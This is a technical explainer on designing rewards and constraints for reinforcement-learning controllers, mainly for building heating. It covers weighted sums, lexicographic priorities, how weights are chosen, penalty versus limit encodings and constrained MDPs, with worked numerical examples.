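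Scoring each run makes the control problem harder. Most learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that a non-linear score breaks this equation, because adding up rewards and then scoring the total no longer gives the same result as scoring each reward and adding the scores. The controller then has to keep track of what has already happened. For example, whether to heat in the afternoon may depend on how cold the morning was.

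A third option is to apply the non-linear rule at every time step and add the results. Mertens and colleagues give the example of collisions, where the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and the risks from many gentle bumps don't add up to the risk from one violent crash. The quadratic penalty on a cold room works the same way, and because it needs only the current temperature, the Bellman equation still holds.

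All of these time scales can matter in one problem. In an example by Mertens and colleagues, software draws up 30-day schedules for three workers of different skill who share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. Each worker's score falls steeply around a daily dose of 25 or a monthly dose of 400, depending on the criterion. When the researchers scored single days, the software learned to keep people on the tasks that suited their skill. This seems to mean that the most skilled worker stays on the most toxic task, which would bring that worker's monthly dose to about 525. Scoring each month's total led to a rotation that held everyone near 400 but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. Scoring the average month protected the two experienced workers but gave the novice more than a fair share of the harm.

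That last contrast may be due more to the learning algorithms than to the criteria. Three workers at exactly 400 score 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. Leaving the novice permanently on the worst task scores nearly 2, because the other two are then safe. A month's total varies little from one run to the next, so this schedule scores better under either criterion. The researchers used a different algorithm for each criterion, and the one that found the rotation seems to have missed a better-scoring schedule.

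### Other ways of combining goals

Several rules can select B. The table applies them to the results of a single day under each policy.

| Rule | A (10, 0) | B (6, 6) | C (0, 10) | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Sum with equal weights (lower is better) | 10 | 12 | 10 | A or C |
| Worst term (lower is better) | 10 | 6 | 10 | B |
| Product of distances below 12 (higher is better) | 24 | 36 | 24 | B |
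| Product of distances below 20 (higher is better) | 200 | 196 | 200 | A or C |
| Least energy with discomfort of at most 6 | 10 | 6 | not allowed | B |
| Comfort first, then energy | first | second | third | A |

The worst-term rule, also known as the Chebyshev rule, minimises the largest weighted cost. It can reach parts of the frontier that no weighted sum selects, but its score depends only on the worst goal. A result of (6, 0) scores the same as (6, 6), so removing the discomfort does not improve the score. Designers often add a small weighted sum to break such ties. The rule still needs weights, since someone has to decide how much energy is as bad as one kelvin-hour.

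A product favors balanced outcomes because a value near zero in any factor pulls down the whole score. The designer must first turn each cost into a benefit, usually by subtracting it from a reference level, and the ranking can depend on that level. In the table, B wins by a clear margin with a reference of 12 but loses to both extremes with a reference of 20. A reference set below two of the costs also makes both factors negative, so their product is positive.

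Multiplying scores protects only what is scored as a separate factor. Mertens and colleagues also combined their daily, monthly and long-run scores by multiplication, hoping this would act like a logical "and", but the software assigned the novice to the worst task even more often than before. Each factor was still a sum over the three workers, so harming one of them could lower a factor by at most a third of its maximum. If they had multiplied the workers' scores instead, sacrificing any worker would have brought the product close to zero.

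Thresholds are easy to explain to an owner or a regulator, and in the example a maximum discomfort of 6 selects B directly. But they give no credit for doing better than required, and a rule that counts how many thresholds a policy meets also treats a small miss the same as a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a more sensible version, which improves the goal that has a threshold until it meets that threshold and only then ranks policies by the other goal.

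### Strict priorities and driving rulebooks

A *lexicographic* rule compares policies on the most important goal first and uses the next goal only to break ties. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive such a rule from the assumption that one outcome is so bad that no gain can justify any increase in its probability. The controller should then minimise that probability and use the remaining goals to choose among equally safe policies.

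They compare strict priority with other methods for a route that has to pass a dangerous area. A penalty for danger or a limit on danger above zero leads to a shortcut through part of the area, while strict priority or a limit of exactly zero leads around it. Strict priority also has a practical advantage over limits on expected totals. In a finite problem with ordinary discounting, strict priority always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting point. With a limit on an expected total, the best policy may need to choose actions at random and may depend on where the run starts.

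Under a strict ranking, the lower goals rarely affect the choice. Measured temperatures almost never tie, so "comfort first, then energy" would accept any energy bill to reduce discomfort by a thousandth of a kelvin-hour. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits only goals that people cannot trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon. A designer can allow some slack in the first goal, but someone then has to choose that threshold. With a slack of 6 units of discomfort, the rule would select B.

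Self-driving cars are a natural place for priorities, because traffic rules conflict and some matter far more than others. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the system used at nuTonomy. Each rule scores how badly a trajectory violates it. A speed-limit rule that returns 1 for any violation is of little use, because once a car has exceeded a 45 km/h limit for a good reason, slowing down again would not lower its score. Measuring the time above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess speed, solves this.

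Ranking the rules settles conflicts between them. "Don't collide" ranks above "don't cross the double line", so the car crosses the line to avoid an obstacle. If an oncoming car occupies the other lane, a rulebook can rank avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding other collisions, and the car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Applied strictly, though, this ranking makes a minor scrape that is the car's fault count as worse than a severe crash that is someone else's.

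A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that can either stay in its lane and pass close to an obstacle, or leave the lane and keep its distance. If neither rule outranks the other, the rulebook leaves the two options unranked. That is useful while regulators are still debating the question, but the car has to choose, so developers add priorities until every trajectory can be ranked. When every rule has its own rank, the result is a lexicographic rule. Rules of equal rank can be merged with a weighted sum, which brings back exchange rates between those rules.

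### Is a single reward enough?

Researchers disagree more broadly about whether one number can express everything a controller should achieve. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. Vamplew and colleagues quote their view that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Silver and co-authors regard methods with several rewards as solutions to special cases, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover those cases too.

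Vamplew and colleagues reverse this argument, treating a single reward as a special case of several rewards. They argue that weighted combinations cannot represent the concave frontier or strict priorities, but agree that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as learning and imitation. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Whether reward can produce intelligence is a much broader question than whether a formula ranks heating policies as the owner would, and the formal results mostly concern the narrower one.

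A good argument for the weighted sum comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) draws on. The theorem assumes that the preferences for each goal, and the combined preference, obey the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. It also assumes that two options that are equally good for every goal are equally good overall. Under these conditions, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values. Someone who accepts them and still wants B has to reject another assumption, most likely that average discomfort measures what the occupants care about.

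Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a single *Markov* reward is enough, meaning one that depends only on the latest observation and action. They found that preferences must satisfy five axioms:

- Any two prospects are comparable, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Preferences don't run in circles.
- Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better (*independence*).
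- For any good, middling and bad prospect, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one (*continuity*).
- An event that has already happened may shrink the difference between two possible futures by a discount factor, but it may not reverse their order.

Bowling and colleagues discuss a taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Having several goals doesn't violate the axioms, but certain ways of combining them do. Strict priorities violate continuity. A limit on an average violates independence as well, as in the building example. If average discomfort may not exceed 5 and energy use should be as low as possible, A is better than B, because B breaks the limit. Suppose a coin toss decides each day between the chosen policy and A. Choosing A still gives an energy use of 10 and a discomfort of 0, while choosing B gives averages of 8 and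 3, which meets the limit and uses less energy. The preference has reversed, although both options were mixed with A in the same proportion. It is debatable whether this makes such limits irrational, since an owner whose contract specifies an average would be right to switch from A to B.

Some simple instructions fail for a different reason. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of telling a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A similar instruction for a building is "air the rooms once a day, either in the morning or in the afternoon". Suppose the controller observes only the time of day. If both schedules earn the highest possible return, then airing and not airing must be equally good in the morning and equally good in the afternoon. Airing twice and never airing then earn the highest return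 too, so no reward can make only the two intended schedules optimal. Letting the controller also observe whether it has already aired the rooms that day removes the problem.

Abel and colleagues also devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for such a task or reports that none exists. They tested randomly generated tasks in very small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for anyone who wants to use the same reward formula for many buildings.

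Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies by several goals only if that ranking comes from a linear weighting of the goals. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express worst-term rules, thresholds or strict priorities, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards can do more, because some set of them can always single out a given group of deterministic policies.

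A single reward can still produce B despite Skalse and Abate's theorem, because they also show that any one fixed policy without random actions is optimal for some Markov reward. A designer could reward the settings that B uses. But the designer would have to know B beforehand, and such a reward gives the controller little information about which of two imperfect policies is better. That information matters because training rarely finds the optimum.

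A more useful solution is to change what the reward measures. If the occupants mind very cold days disproportionately, the reward can penalize the square of each day's discomfort. With a weight of 1 on energy and 0.1 on squared discomfort, the total penalty is 10 for A, 6 + 3.6 = 9.6 for B and 10 for C, so minimizing the weighted sum now selects B. B also beats the mixture of A and C, whose average penalty is still 10. But this only works if the weight on squared discomfort is between about 0.094 and 0.111, and the controller must observe how much discomfort has already accumulated that day.

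Goals that matter over different periods are also hard to combine. Occupants notice a cold room within minutes, while a worn compressor may not fail for years, so it seems reasonable to discount future wear more slowly than future discomfort. Pitis proves that no single Markov reward can consistently combine goals with different discount factors. In his example, a day of play is worth 0.5 and future play loses half its value per day, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and future work loses a tenth. Always working is worth 3.00 and always playing 1.00, but playing today and working from tomorrow onward is worth 3.20. The same calculation applies the next day, so the agent keeps postponing work and ends up always playing, the worst of the three options. Pitis's remedy is to let the controller remember part of its history, which adds one parameter per goal. Most designers avoid the inconsistency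 by using one discount factor for every goal, which makes distant wear count for almost nothing.

Vamplew and colleagues also give a practical reason for keeping the goals separate during training. A controller trained only on the weighted sum has no basis for adapting when the weights change. If it instead learns about energy and discomfort separately, it can prepare policies for several sets of weights and switch between them immediately, for example when the electricity tariff doubles.

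## Choosing the weights

Most designers choose the weights in a reward by trial and error. Eisuke Togashi's December 2025 review of reward design for heating and cooling covered 79 studies and found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial, according to Liebeskind and colleagues. Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had published driving papers how they had designed their rewards, and received answers about eight papers. In all eight cases, the researchers had written a weighted sum, trained a controller, looked at how it behaved and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

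This process can produce a working controller, but the final weights then depend on the algorithm and the simulator as well as on how much people value comfort or energy.

### How trial and error distorts a reward

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied the process in Hungry-Thirsty, a small simulated grid with food in one place and water in another. An agent moves around the grid, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and should spend as much time as possible not hungry. The designer sets the reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. According to *LiveTune* (2023), which reused the setup in a later study, 30 experts from leading US universities each had an hour to design a reward, pick one of three learning algorithms and adjust settings such as the learning rate.

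Booth and colleagues found that the experts' rewards were overfitted, meaning they suited one algorithm and its settings but not others. Separate computational experiments confirmed that this can happen, probably because a designer sees only the trained behaviour. If an algorithm explores too little, the designer may fix the problem by increasing the bonus for finding water, and then keep the larger bonus. A better algorithm might exploit it.

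The experts also tended to rate each situation by itself, although the algorithm maximises the total reward. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 otherwise. Each rating looks reasonable, but an agent that stays beside the water and never eats earns 0.8 at every step. An agent that walks back and forth, spending half its time fed and not thirsty and the other half thirsty, earns only 0.5 per step on average. A designer would make the same mistake in a building by giving a generous score to "cold but well ventilated".

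Later studies in this setting have mostly tested tools for designers, so they don't show how common the overfitting is. *LiveTune* let seven participants change the reward during training. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners chose between finished reward functions on behalf of someone else.

Liebeskind and colleagues tried twelve comfort weights, from 0.02 to 2, on the Brussels heat pump. At the lower weights, different algorithms produced very different results with the same weight. At 0.07, the MPC controller left the heat pump off, while the learning controllers had already begun to heat. One low-effort precaution is to train a second algorithm with the chosen weights before accepting them.

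### Putting a price on each goal

If every term is in money, the weights are prices that other people can check. Electricity has a tariff, and a designer can price a compressor start from the cost of replacing the compressor, as Ahmed and colleagues did. The designer can also add a carbon price, but this counts carbon twice if the tariff already includes a carbon tax. When the tariff rises, heating automatically becomes more expensive in the reward, which keeps the trade-off up to date.

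The units need care. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, describe two earlier controllers for the same Brussels house that minimised

cost + 10 × discomfort

with discomfort in kelvin-hours. The 10 looks like a price of €10 per kelvin-hour. But BOPTEST gives cost per square metre, so for the whole 192 m² house the formula values one kelvin-hour at €1,920. Wang and colleagues describe the factor as something to tune carefully, so perhaps nobody meant it as a price.

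Discomfort has no market price, so the designer has to infer one from people's choices. Suppose a building manager would pay at most €3 to avoid one hour at 2 K below the comfort band. This implies a weight of €1.50 per kelvin-hour. The designer can check whether a linear penalty is suitable by asking about other deviations. At the same weight, avoiding two hours at 1 K should also be worth €3, and avoiding one hour at 4 K should be worth €6. If the manager would instead pay €1.50 and €12, no linear weight fits all three answers. A penalty proportional to the square of the deviation does, if it is set at €0.75 for each hour at 1 K.

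Existing behaviour gives a rough lower bound on the value of comfort. In the previous section's example room, holding 20 °C instead of 19 °C costs 4 cents an hour, so a manager who knowingly does so values a kelvin-hour at 4 cents or more. But many managers have never considered the question, and their settings may just be what an installer chose years ago. Asking directly is also difficult. DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane had trouble eliciting such penalties for cooling plants, as a later section describes.

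Other people's weights are also easier to interpret as prices. Liebeskind and colleagues divide energy use by a reference of 0.5 kWh per square metre per day, which is 96 kWh a day for the whole house. If the comfort weight is w, using 96 kWh in a day adds the same penalty as 24/w kelvin-hours of discomfort, so one kelvin-hour is worth 4w kWh of electricity. The table converts some of their weights to prices at the previous section's tariff of €0.24 per kWh.

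| Comfort weight | Electricity per kelvin-hour | Price per kelvin-hour | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.07 | 0.28 kWh | €0.07 | MPC leaves the heat pump off |
| 0.107 | 0.43 kWh | €0.10 | MPC heats |
| 0.4 | 1.6 kWh | €0.38 | Energy use rises only slowly above this weight |
| 2 | 8 kWh | €1.92 | Highest weight in the main tests |
| 100 | 400 kWh | €96 | Much higher energy use for little extra comfort |

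The manager's €1.50 corresponds to a weight of about 1.6. A weight of 100 makes the penalty for one kelvin-hour equal to the penalty for using 400 kWh, almost as much electricity as the existing controller used in the whole fortnight. Few owners would agree to that if they saw the conversion.

### Scaling the terms against a baseline

Many designers scale the terms to similar sizes instead of using prices. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) uses the default reward of Sinergym, an open-source building simulator. This reward multiplies power by one scaling constant and degrees outside the comfort band by another, then weights power by ω and comfort by 1 − ω. According to the study, ω expresses the preference between energy and comfort only if the scaling constants are right.

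For example, the equipment might draw 5,000 W while the room is 1 K too cold. With constants of 0.0001 per watt and 1 per kelvin, equal weights of 0.5 give penalties of 0.25 for power and 0.5 for comfort. If the designer chooses 0.001 per watt instead, the power penalty rises tenfold to 2.5, even though the weights are still equal.

*Building2Building* divides each step's energy use by the measured average use of a conventional controller in the same type of building and climate, so that one weight can work for 6,000 simulated buildings. The comfort term stays in squared degrees, because a degree means the same everywhere. With an energy weight of 1, using as much energy as the conventional controller carries the same penalty as having every room 1 K away from its target.

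The scaling worked only partly. The benchmark's developers tried energy weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 in two types of building. The temperatures hardly changed in a medium office, but in a small office high weights led to a controller that switched off the heating and cooling.

One likely reason is that average energy use poorly predicts how much energy one degree saves. In the example room, heating demand is proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. Lowering the room from 20 to 19 °C saves 5 percent of the baseline's energy when it is 0 °C outside and 10 percent when it is 10 °C outside. A weight scaled to each climate's average use therefore rewards the cooler room twice as much in the milder climate.

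Poor training may also have contributed. At a weight of 5, switching everything off saves 5 points per step in average conditions. This is worthwhile only if the temperature stays within about 2.2 K of its target, since 2.2 squared is roughly 5. If the small office's temperature drifted further, a better policy existed and the algorithm failed to find it.

The benchmark uses a weight of 0.5 for its standard tasks because no controller in a small set of test buildings switched off at that value. Choosing the weight this way is still trial and error, although one trial now covers many buildings. Scaling makes the weights easier to transfer, but someone has to decide how much comfort is worth.

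### Weights that change with the weather

Wang and colleagues let the comfort weight depend on the outdoor temperature, to save energy in mild weather and protect comfort in extreme weather. Their reward is

αC + (1 − α)E

where C scores comfort and E scores energy. In winter, the weight is

α = 1 / (1 + exp(17.5 − |outdoor temperature − reference temperature|))

The daytime reference is 22.5 °C, so comfort and energy have equal weights when it is 5 °C outdoors. Comfort has 95 percent of the weight at 2 °C and 5 percent at 8 °C. The ratio of the comfort weight to the energy weight falls about 400-fold over those six degrees.

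In practice, the change is less drastic because the energy term also depends on comfort. If heating uses 30 percent of the maximum power, the energy score is 0.7 when the room is inside the comfort band and −0.7 when it is too cold. Even with all the weight on energy, the controller has a strong incentive to keep the room in the band.

Wang and colleagues compared this design with a fixed weight of 0.5 in the Brussels house and in a small office with Denver weather. The changing weight used less energy in both buildings and kept the house considerably more comfortable. But they tried only one fixed weight, and a better one might have done as well. They also set the 17.5-degree threshold empirically, so the formula still needed tuning.

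The summer formula, as printed, gives comfort too little weight in very hot weather. It reverses the sign inside the exponential, so the comfort weight falls as the outdoor temperature moves away from the reference in either direction. The weight is 50 percent at 40 °C and 5 percent at 43 °C. The office test did not reveal this because outdoor temperatures there only slightly exceeded 25 °C.

There is also no clear reason for the weight to follow the weather. The energy term already penalizes each degree of heating more in cold weather, while occupants presumably dislike a cold room as much on a mild day as on a freezing one. A varying weight also rewards the controller for moving discomfort into the hours when it is weighted least. Varying the weight can be justified, for example to protect frail residents in a cold spell, but the designer should be able to state the reason.

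### Trying many weights and choosing a result

A designer can train many controllers, each with a different weight, plot their energy use against their discomfort, and let the responsible person pick a point on the plot instead of a weight. People often find it easier to choose between two results than to decide how much energy to use to avoid a kelvin-hour of discomfort.

In the Brussels house, raising the weight from 0.375 to 2 increased the MPC controller's energy use by 3 percent and cut its discomfort by more than half. Over a fortnight, that meant about €3 more for electricity and roughly 8 kelvin-hours less discomfort. Moving from a weight of 2 to a strict comfort requirement took another 13 kWh, or about €3.20, for each kelvin-hour avoided. With one of the learning algorithms, the same move took 75 kWh, or about €18, per kelvin-hour. A manager who values a kelvin-hour at €1.50 would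 accept the increase to 2 but reject the strict requirement in both cases.

The main drawback is the amount of computing. Liebeskind and colleagues searched separately for good algorithm settings at each weight, using 128 trials of three learners each. For twelve weights, that makes 4,608 learners per algorithm, though the search stopped many of them early. Two goals need only one ratio of weights, but five goals need four, and trying twelve values for each ratio would give 20,736 combinations.

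*Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) trained one policy with an energy weight of 0.1 and rescored its results with other weights instead of training a new policy for each. As the energy weight rose, the default strategy eventually scored higher than the trained policy. This shows the weight at which the ranking of the two existing controllers changes, but not what a controller trained with the higher weight would have achieved.

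Multi-objective reinforcement learning aims to produce the whole set of policies in one training process. The algorithm learns about energy and discomfort separately and combines them only when it chooses an action. Some methods give the weights to the neural network as an extra input, so one network can act according to any weights in the range it trained on. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, by Hayes and colleagues, recommends such methods when the weights are unknown before training.

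For a weighted sum, the set needs only to contain at least one best policy for every weighting. An algorithm that searches only for this set can miss compromises like policy B in the previous section, which is not the best under any weighting.

A building's control software can also compute a new set of compromises before each action, as in the room-control scheme that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe. Temperature and carbon dioxide change slowly, so the software can spend several minutes on each search, which would be impossible for a car in traffic.

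### Learning the weights from people's choices

Software can also infer weights from many comparisons. Someone looks at pairs of recorded runs and says which one is better, and the software adjusts the reward until the preferred runs have higher returns. The usual method assumes that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns. Suppose one day costs €10 with no discomfort and another costs €7 with two kelvin-hours. At €1.50 per kelvin-hour the returns are equal, so the formula predicts an even split. At €2 it predicts that people choose the warmer day 73 percent of the time. If they choose it more often than that, the software raises the weight.

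Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether comparisons help people who set weights by hand. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to suit an expert's preferences. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips, the expert's choice in each pair, and each clip's return under the practitioner's current weights. Six also saw an alignment score. If there are no ties, this score is the number of pairs where the reward's ranking matches the expert's choice, minus the number where it doesn't, divided by the total number of pairs. Matching on 12 of the 15 pairs gives 0.6.

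Controllers trained with the final weights landed on the pad 63 percent of the time in the group with the score and 20 percent in the group without it. The 20 percent is an average over five people with a standard error of 20 percentage points, which seems to mean that one person's weights worked almost perfectly and the other four people's hardly ever worked. The study is good evidence that setting eight weights by hand is difficult, but weaker evidence for the size of the improvement. The task was still laborious with the score, taking an average of 44 adjustments, compared with 50 without it.

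Muslimani and colleagues then learned the reward directly by maximising a smooth version of the score. In three standard simulated tasks, controllers trained with these rewards did as well as or better than those trained with rewards from the usual method. The smooth score also limits how much any single pair can count, so a few mistaken answers do less damage.

Comparisons cover only the situations that people have seen. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a learned reward can have low error on its data and still produce a poor policy, mainly because optimisation takes the controller into situations outside the data. If no recorded run includes a frozen office, the software cannot learn from the comparisons how bad it is to let one freeze.

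Software can also infer weights from operators' past behaviour by searching for those that would make their actions optimal. This assumes that the operators controlled the plant well. The existing controller in the Brussels house used more energy than several alternatives and was also less comfortable, so no positive weights on those two goals could make it optimal. To fit its behaviour, an algorithm would have to add another goal or treat many of the controller's actions as errors.

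Designers can also ask a language model to write the reward from a description of the task. In some systems, the model then revises its code based on how a trained controller behaved. Muslimani and colleagues left such tools out of their study because participants would have had to wait too long for a controller to train in each round. Using a language model saves programming work, but someone still has to decide which trained controller is best, and that decision involves the same trade-offs. A later section examines one such reward line by line.

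### Who should choose

Choosing the weights means choosing between people's interests. When a landlord pays for heating and tenants live with the temperature, a low weight on comfort saves the landlord money but makes the tenants less comfortable. An engineer who adjusts the weight until the graphs look good makes this choice for them, often without noticing.

The choice of weights should belong to someone responsible for both the energy bill and complaints about comfort, such as a facility manager following a policy agreed with the tenants. The engineer should show what each option would do and turn the chosen one into a formula. The price of discomfort should also depend on how many people are in each room. At 30 cents per person for each kelvin-hour of discomfort, one kelvin-hour in a room of ten costs €3.

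When the parties disagree, a sweep of the weights can show how much money the disagreement involves. In the Brussels house, a landlord might propose €0.36 per kelvin-hour and a tenant €1.92. With MPC, those prices correspond to the weights of 0.375 and 2, so the dispute is over about €3 a fortnight, and knowing this may help them settle quickly.

Whoever chooses a weight should record it with its units and the reason for it. Knox and colleagues found that only one of ten driving papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. "Comfort weight 1.6" means little without those details, but a tenant can understand and dispute "€1.50 per kelvin-hour".

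## Deciding which requirements should be limits instead of penalties

If the reward only penalizes breaking a rule, a well-trained controller will break it whenever doing so earns more than the penalty. Suppose the reward subtracts €500 for each hour a plant runs above a limit, but running above it earns an extra €800 an hour. The best policy is to break the limit every hour, for a net gain of €300 each time. Raising the penalty to €1,000 stops this until an energy shortage raises the gain to €1,200.

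In optimisation theory, the €800 is called the *shadow price* of the limit, the amount the plant would save by exceeding the limit by one more unit. A penalty protects a requirement only while it is higher than the shadow price, which changes with tariffs, weather and equipment. In the earlier heating example, the shadow price was the 4 cents per kelvin-hour at which the best policy switched from no heating to full comfort.

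New York City's Local Law 97 caps the yearly emissions of most buildings larger than 25,000 square feet and sets a fine of up to $268 for each tonne above the cap. If the owner puts a penalty of $268 per tonne in the reward, the controller will exceed the cap whenever avoiding a tonne costs more than that. An owner who intends to comply with a law like this needs to make the cap a limit on the controller instead.

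Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend penalties for preferences and limits for requirements that nobody may trade away, partly for the sake of accountability. Raising a carbon dioxide limit from 1,000 to 1,200 parts per million is a visible decision, while lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect and look like routine tuning. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) adds that a limit keeps its meaning when other limits are added, whereas penalty weights can interact in unexpected ways.

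### How the form of a rule determines its encoding

| Form of the rule | Example | Encoding | What the controller must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at every moment | Minimum outdoor air | Restricted actions, or a bound on every predicted state | Current readings |
| Limit on an average or total | Monthly emissions | A budget that shrinks as the plant uses it | Budget used so far and time left |
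| Limit on probability | At most 5 percent of time steps outside the band | A cost of 1 per violation, or a safety margin | Number of violations so far |
| Duty to report | Yearly emissions report | A separate log | Nothing extra |

Minimum ventilation is the simplest limit to enforce because the controller sets the airflow directly, so the software can reject any setting below the required minimum. A temperature limit is harder because temperature is a result of the action, and the software needs a model to predict which actions will keep the room within the limit.

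One regulation can combine several forms of limit. For most large combustion plants, the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive requires that no monthly average exceeds the emission limit, that no daily average exceeds 110 percent of it, and that 95 percent of the hourly averages in a year stay below 200 percent of it. To comply, a controller needs the running averages for the day and the month, and the number of hours above 200 percent so far that year. A plant that runs all 8,760 hours of the year is allowed 438 hours above that level.

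Without this information, the best policy may be impossible to learn. *SCPO* (2023) illustrates this with a ten-step problem in which the total cost may not exceed 5. The controller reaches that total at step 5 and must then change its action, but it cannot tell when to do so unless it observes the accumulated cost. *Saute RL* (2022) therefore adds the remaining budget to the state. Ignoring discounting, the update is

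remaining budget = previous budget − cost of this step

The starting budget is another input, so one trained controller can work with different budgets. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calculates whether an action would leave enough budget to finish the run safely, and rules it out if not.

### A kelvin-hour budget in an occupied house

Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, let the user set an average amount of discomfort instead of a penalty weight. If α is the allowance per 15-minute step and v the discomfort in that step, the controller keeps an account η:

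η(t) = η(t − 1) + K(α − v(t))

where K sets how strongly the controller reacts. When discomfort has been below the allowance, η rises and the controller widens the temperature band, by at most 1 K in the simulations. When discomfort has exceeded the allowance, it narrows the band by a margin that covers forecast errors.

They tested this in the same simulated Brussels house that Liebeskind and colleagues used. With an allowance of 0.02 kelvin-hours per step, or about 27 over a fortnight, average discomfort was between 0.0194 and 0.0200 per step across four prediction models and several levels of sensor and forecast error. In an occupied Swiss house, six-day trials with allowances of 0.015 and 0.030 ended with discomfort of 0.0145 and 0.0278. A third trial, with an allowance of 0.050, reached only 0.0284 because the weather was mild.

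In the simulated house, raising the budget from 0.005 to 0.050 per step increased the energy saving over the standard controller only from 31.9 to 35.7 percent. For the whole house, the extra saving is worth about €6 a fortnight at €0.24 per kWh, but it adds roughly 60 kelvin-hours of discomfort. Few owners would accept an hour at one degree too cold to save ten cents.

An average also doesn't show when the discomfort occurs. The simulated house is empty for about 40 percent of the week, when the band widens to 16–30 °C and violations are rare. An allowance of 0.02 therefore corresponds to an average of 0.08 K over all hours but permits about 0.13 K over the hours when people are home. The 1 K cap on widening the band prevents the controller from saving up its allowance and using it on one very cold evening.

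### Limits on probability and duties to report

A designer can limit how often violations occur by counting each one as 1 and capping the average. Shi and Jones cite their earlier controller for a campus building, which kept the average share of time steps outside the comfort band at 5 percent and used 20.5 percent less energy than the standard controller. MPC can also aim for a band narrower than the required one. If 98 percent of past forecast errors were smaller than 0.4 K, planning for at least 20.4 °C should keep most readings above 20 °C.

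The rule has to state the period its probability limit covers, such as a single time step or a whole day. If each 15-minute step had a 1 percent chance of violation and violations were independent, 62 percent of days would have at least one. Real violations tend to cluster, so fewer days would be affected, but a 1 percent limit per step is still very different from a 1 percent limit per day.

A duty to report does not restrict the controller's actions, so it usually needs no term in the reward. The plant needs a log that follows the regulator's definitions and the controller cannot alter. If the reward penalises recorded violations and the controller can influence the recording, it gets the same reward for hiding a violation as for preventing one.

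### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the reward and the limited quantity separate. The learner looks for the policy π that maximises

J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵏ rₖ] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γ_cᵏ cₖ] ≤ d

where r is the reward, c the cost of a violation, γ and γ_c their discount factors, and d the limit. In a building, r might be minus the energy used and c the degrees outside the comfort band.

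The usual way to solve this problem is to multiply the cost by an adjustable penalty weight λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*. Training repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the expected total cost J_c of the current policy, often with a second neural network.
2. Set λ to λ + η(J_c − d), but never below zero. The step size η controls how fast λ changes.
3. Improve the policy on J_r − λJ_c, then return to the first step.

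While the policy breaks the limit, the penalty grows. Once the policy stays below the limit, the penalty shrinks.

The three heating policies from the section on weighted sums have daily energy and discomfort of (10, 0) for A, (6, 6) for B and (0, 10) for C. Suppose average discomfort may not exceed 6 and η is 0.05. When λ is below 1, C scores best and exceeds the limit by 4, so each round raises λ by 0.2. When λ is above 1, A scores best and is 6 below the limit, so each round lowers λ by 0.3.

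The multiplier eventually moves back and forth around 1, with about three rounds of C for every two of A. Averaged over those rounds, discomfort is exactly 6 and energy use is 4, which is better than B. But an engineer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets either C, which breaks the limit, or A, which uses more energy than necessary.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend damping the updates when they oscillate. They also show that the step size is easier to choose than a penalty weight. In a small classification task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 percent. None of 20 fixed penalty weights came within one percentage point of that target, but 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but it would have required more training runs.

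### What a limit on an expected total still allows

An expected total is an average over many runs, so individual runs can exceed it. A controller that chooses C at random on 60 percent of days and A on the rest meets the limit of 6 but leaves the building far too cold on most days. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about single actions and proposes turning the remaining budget into a limit on each action's cost.

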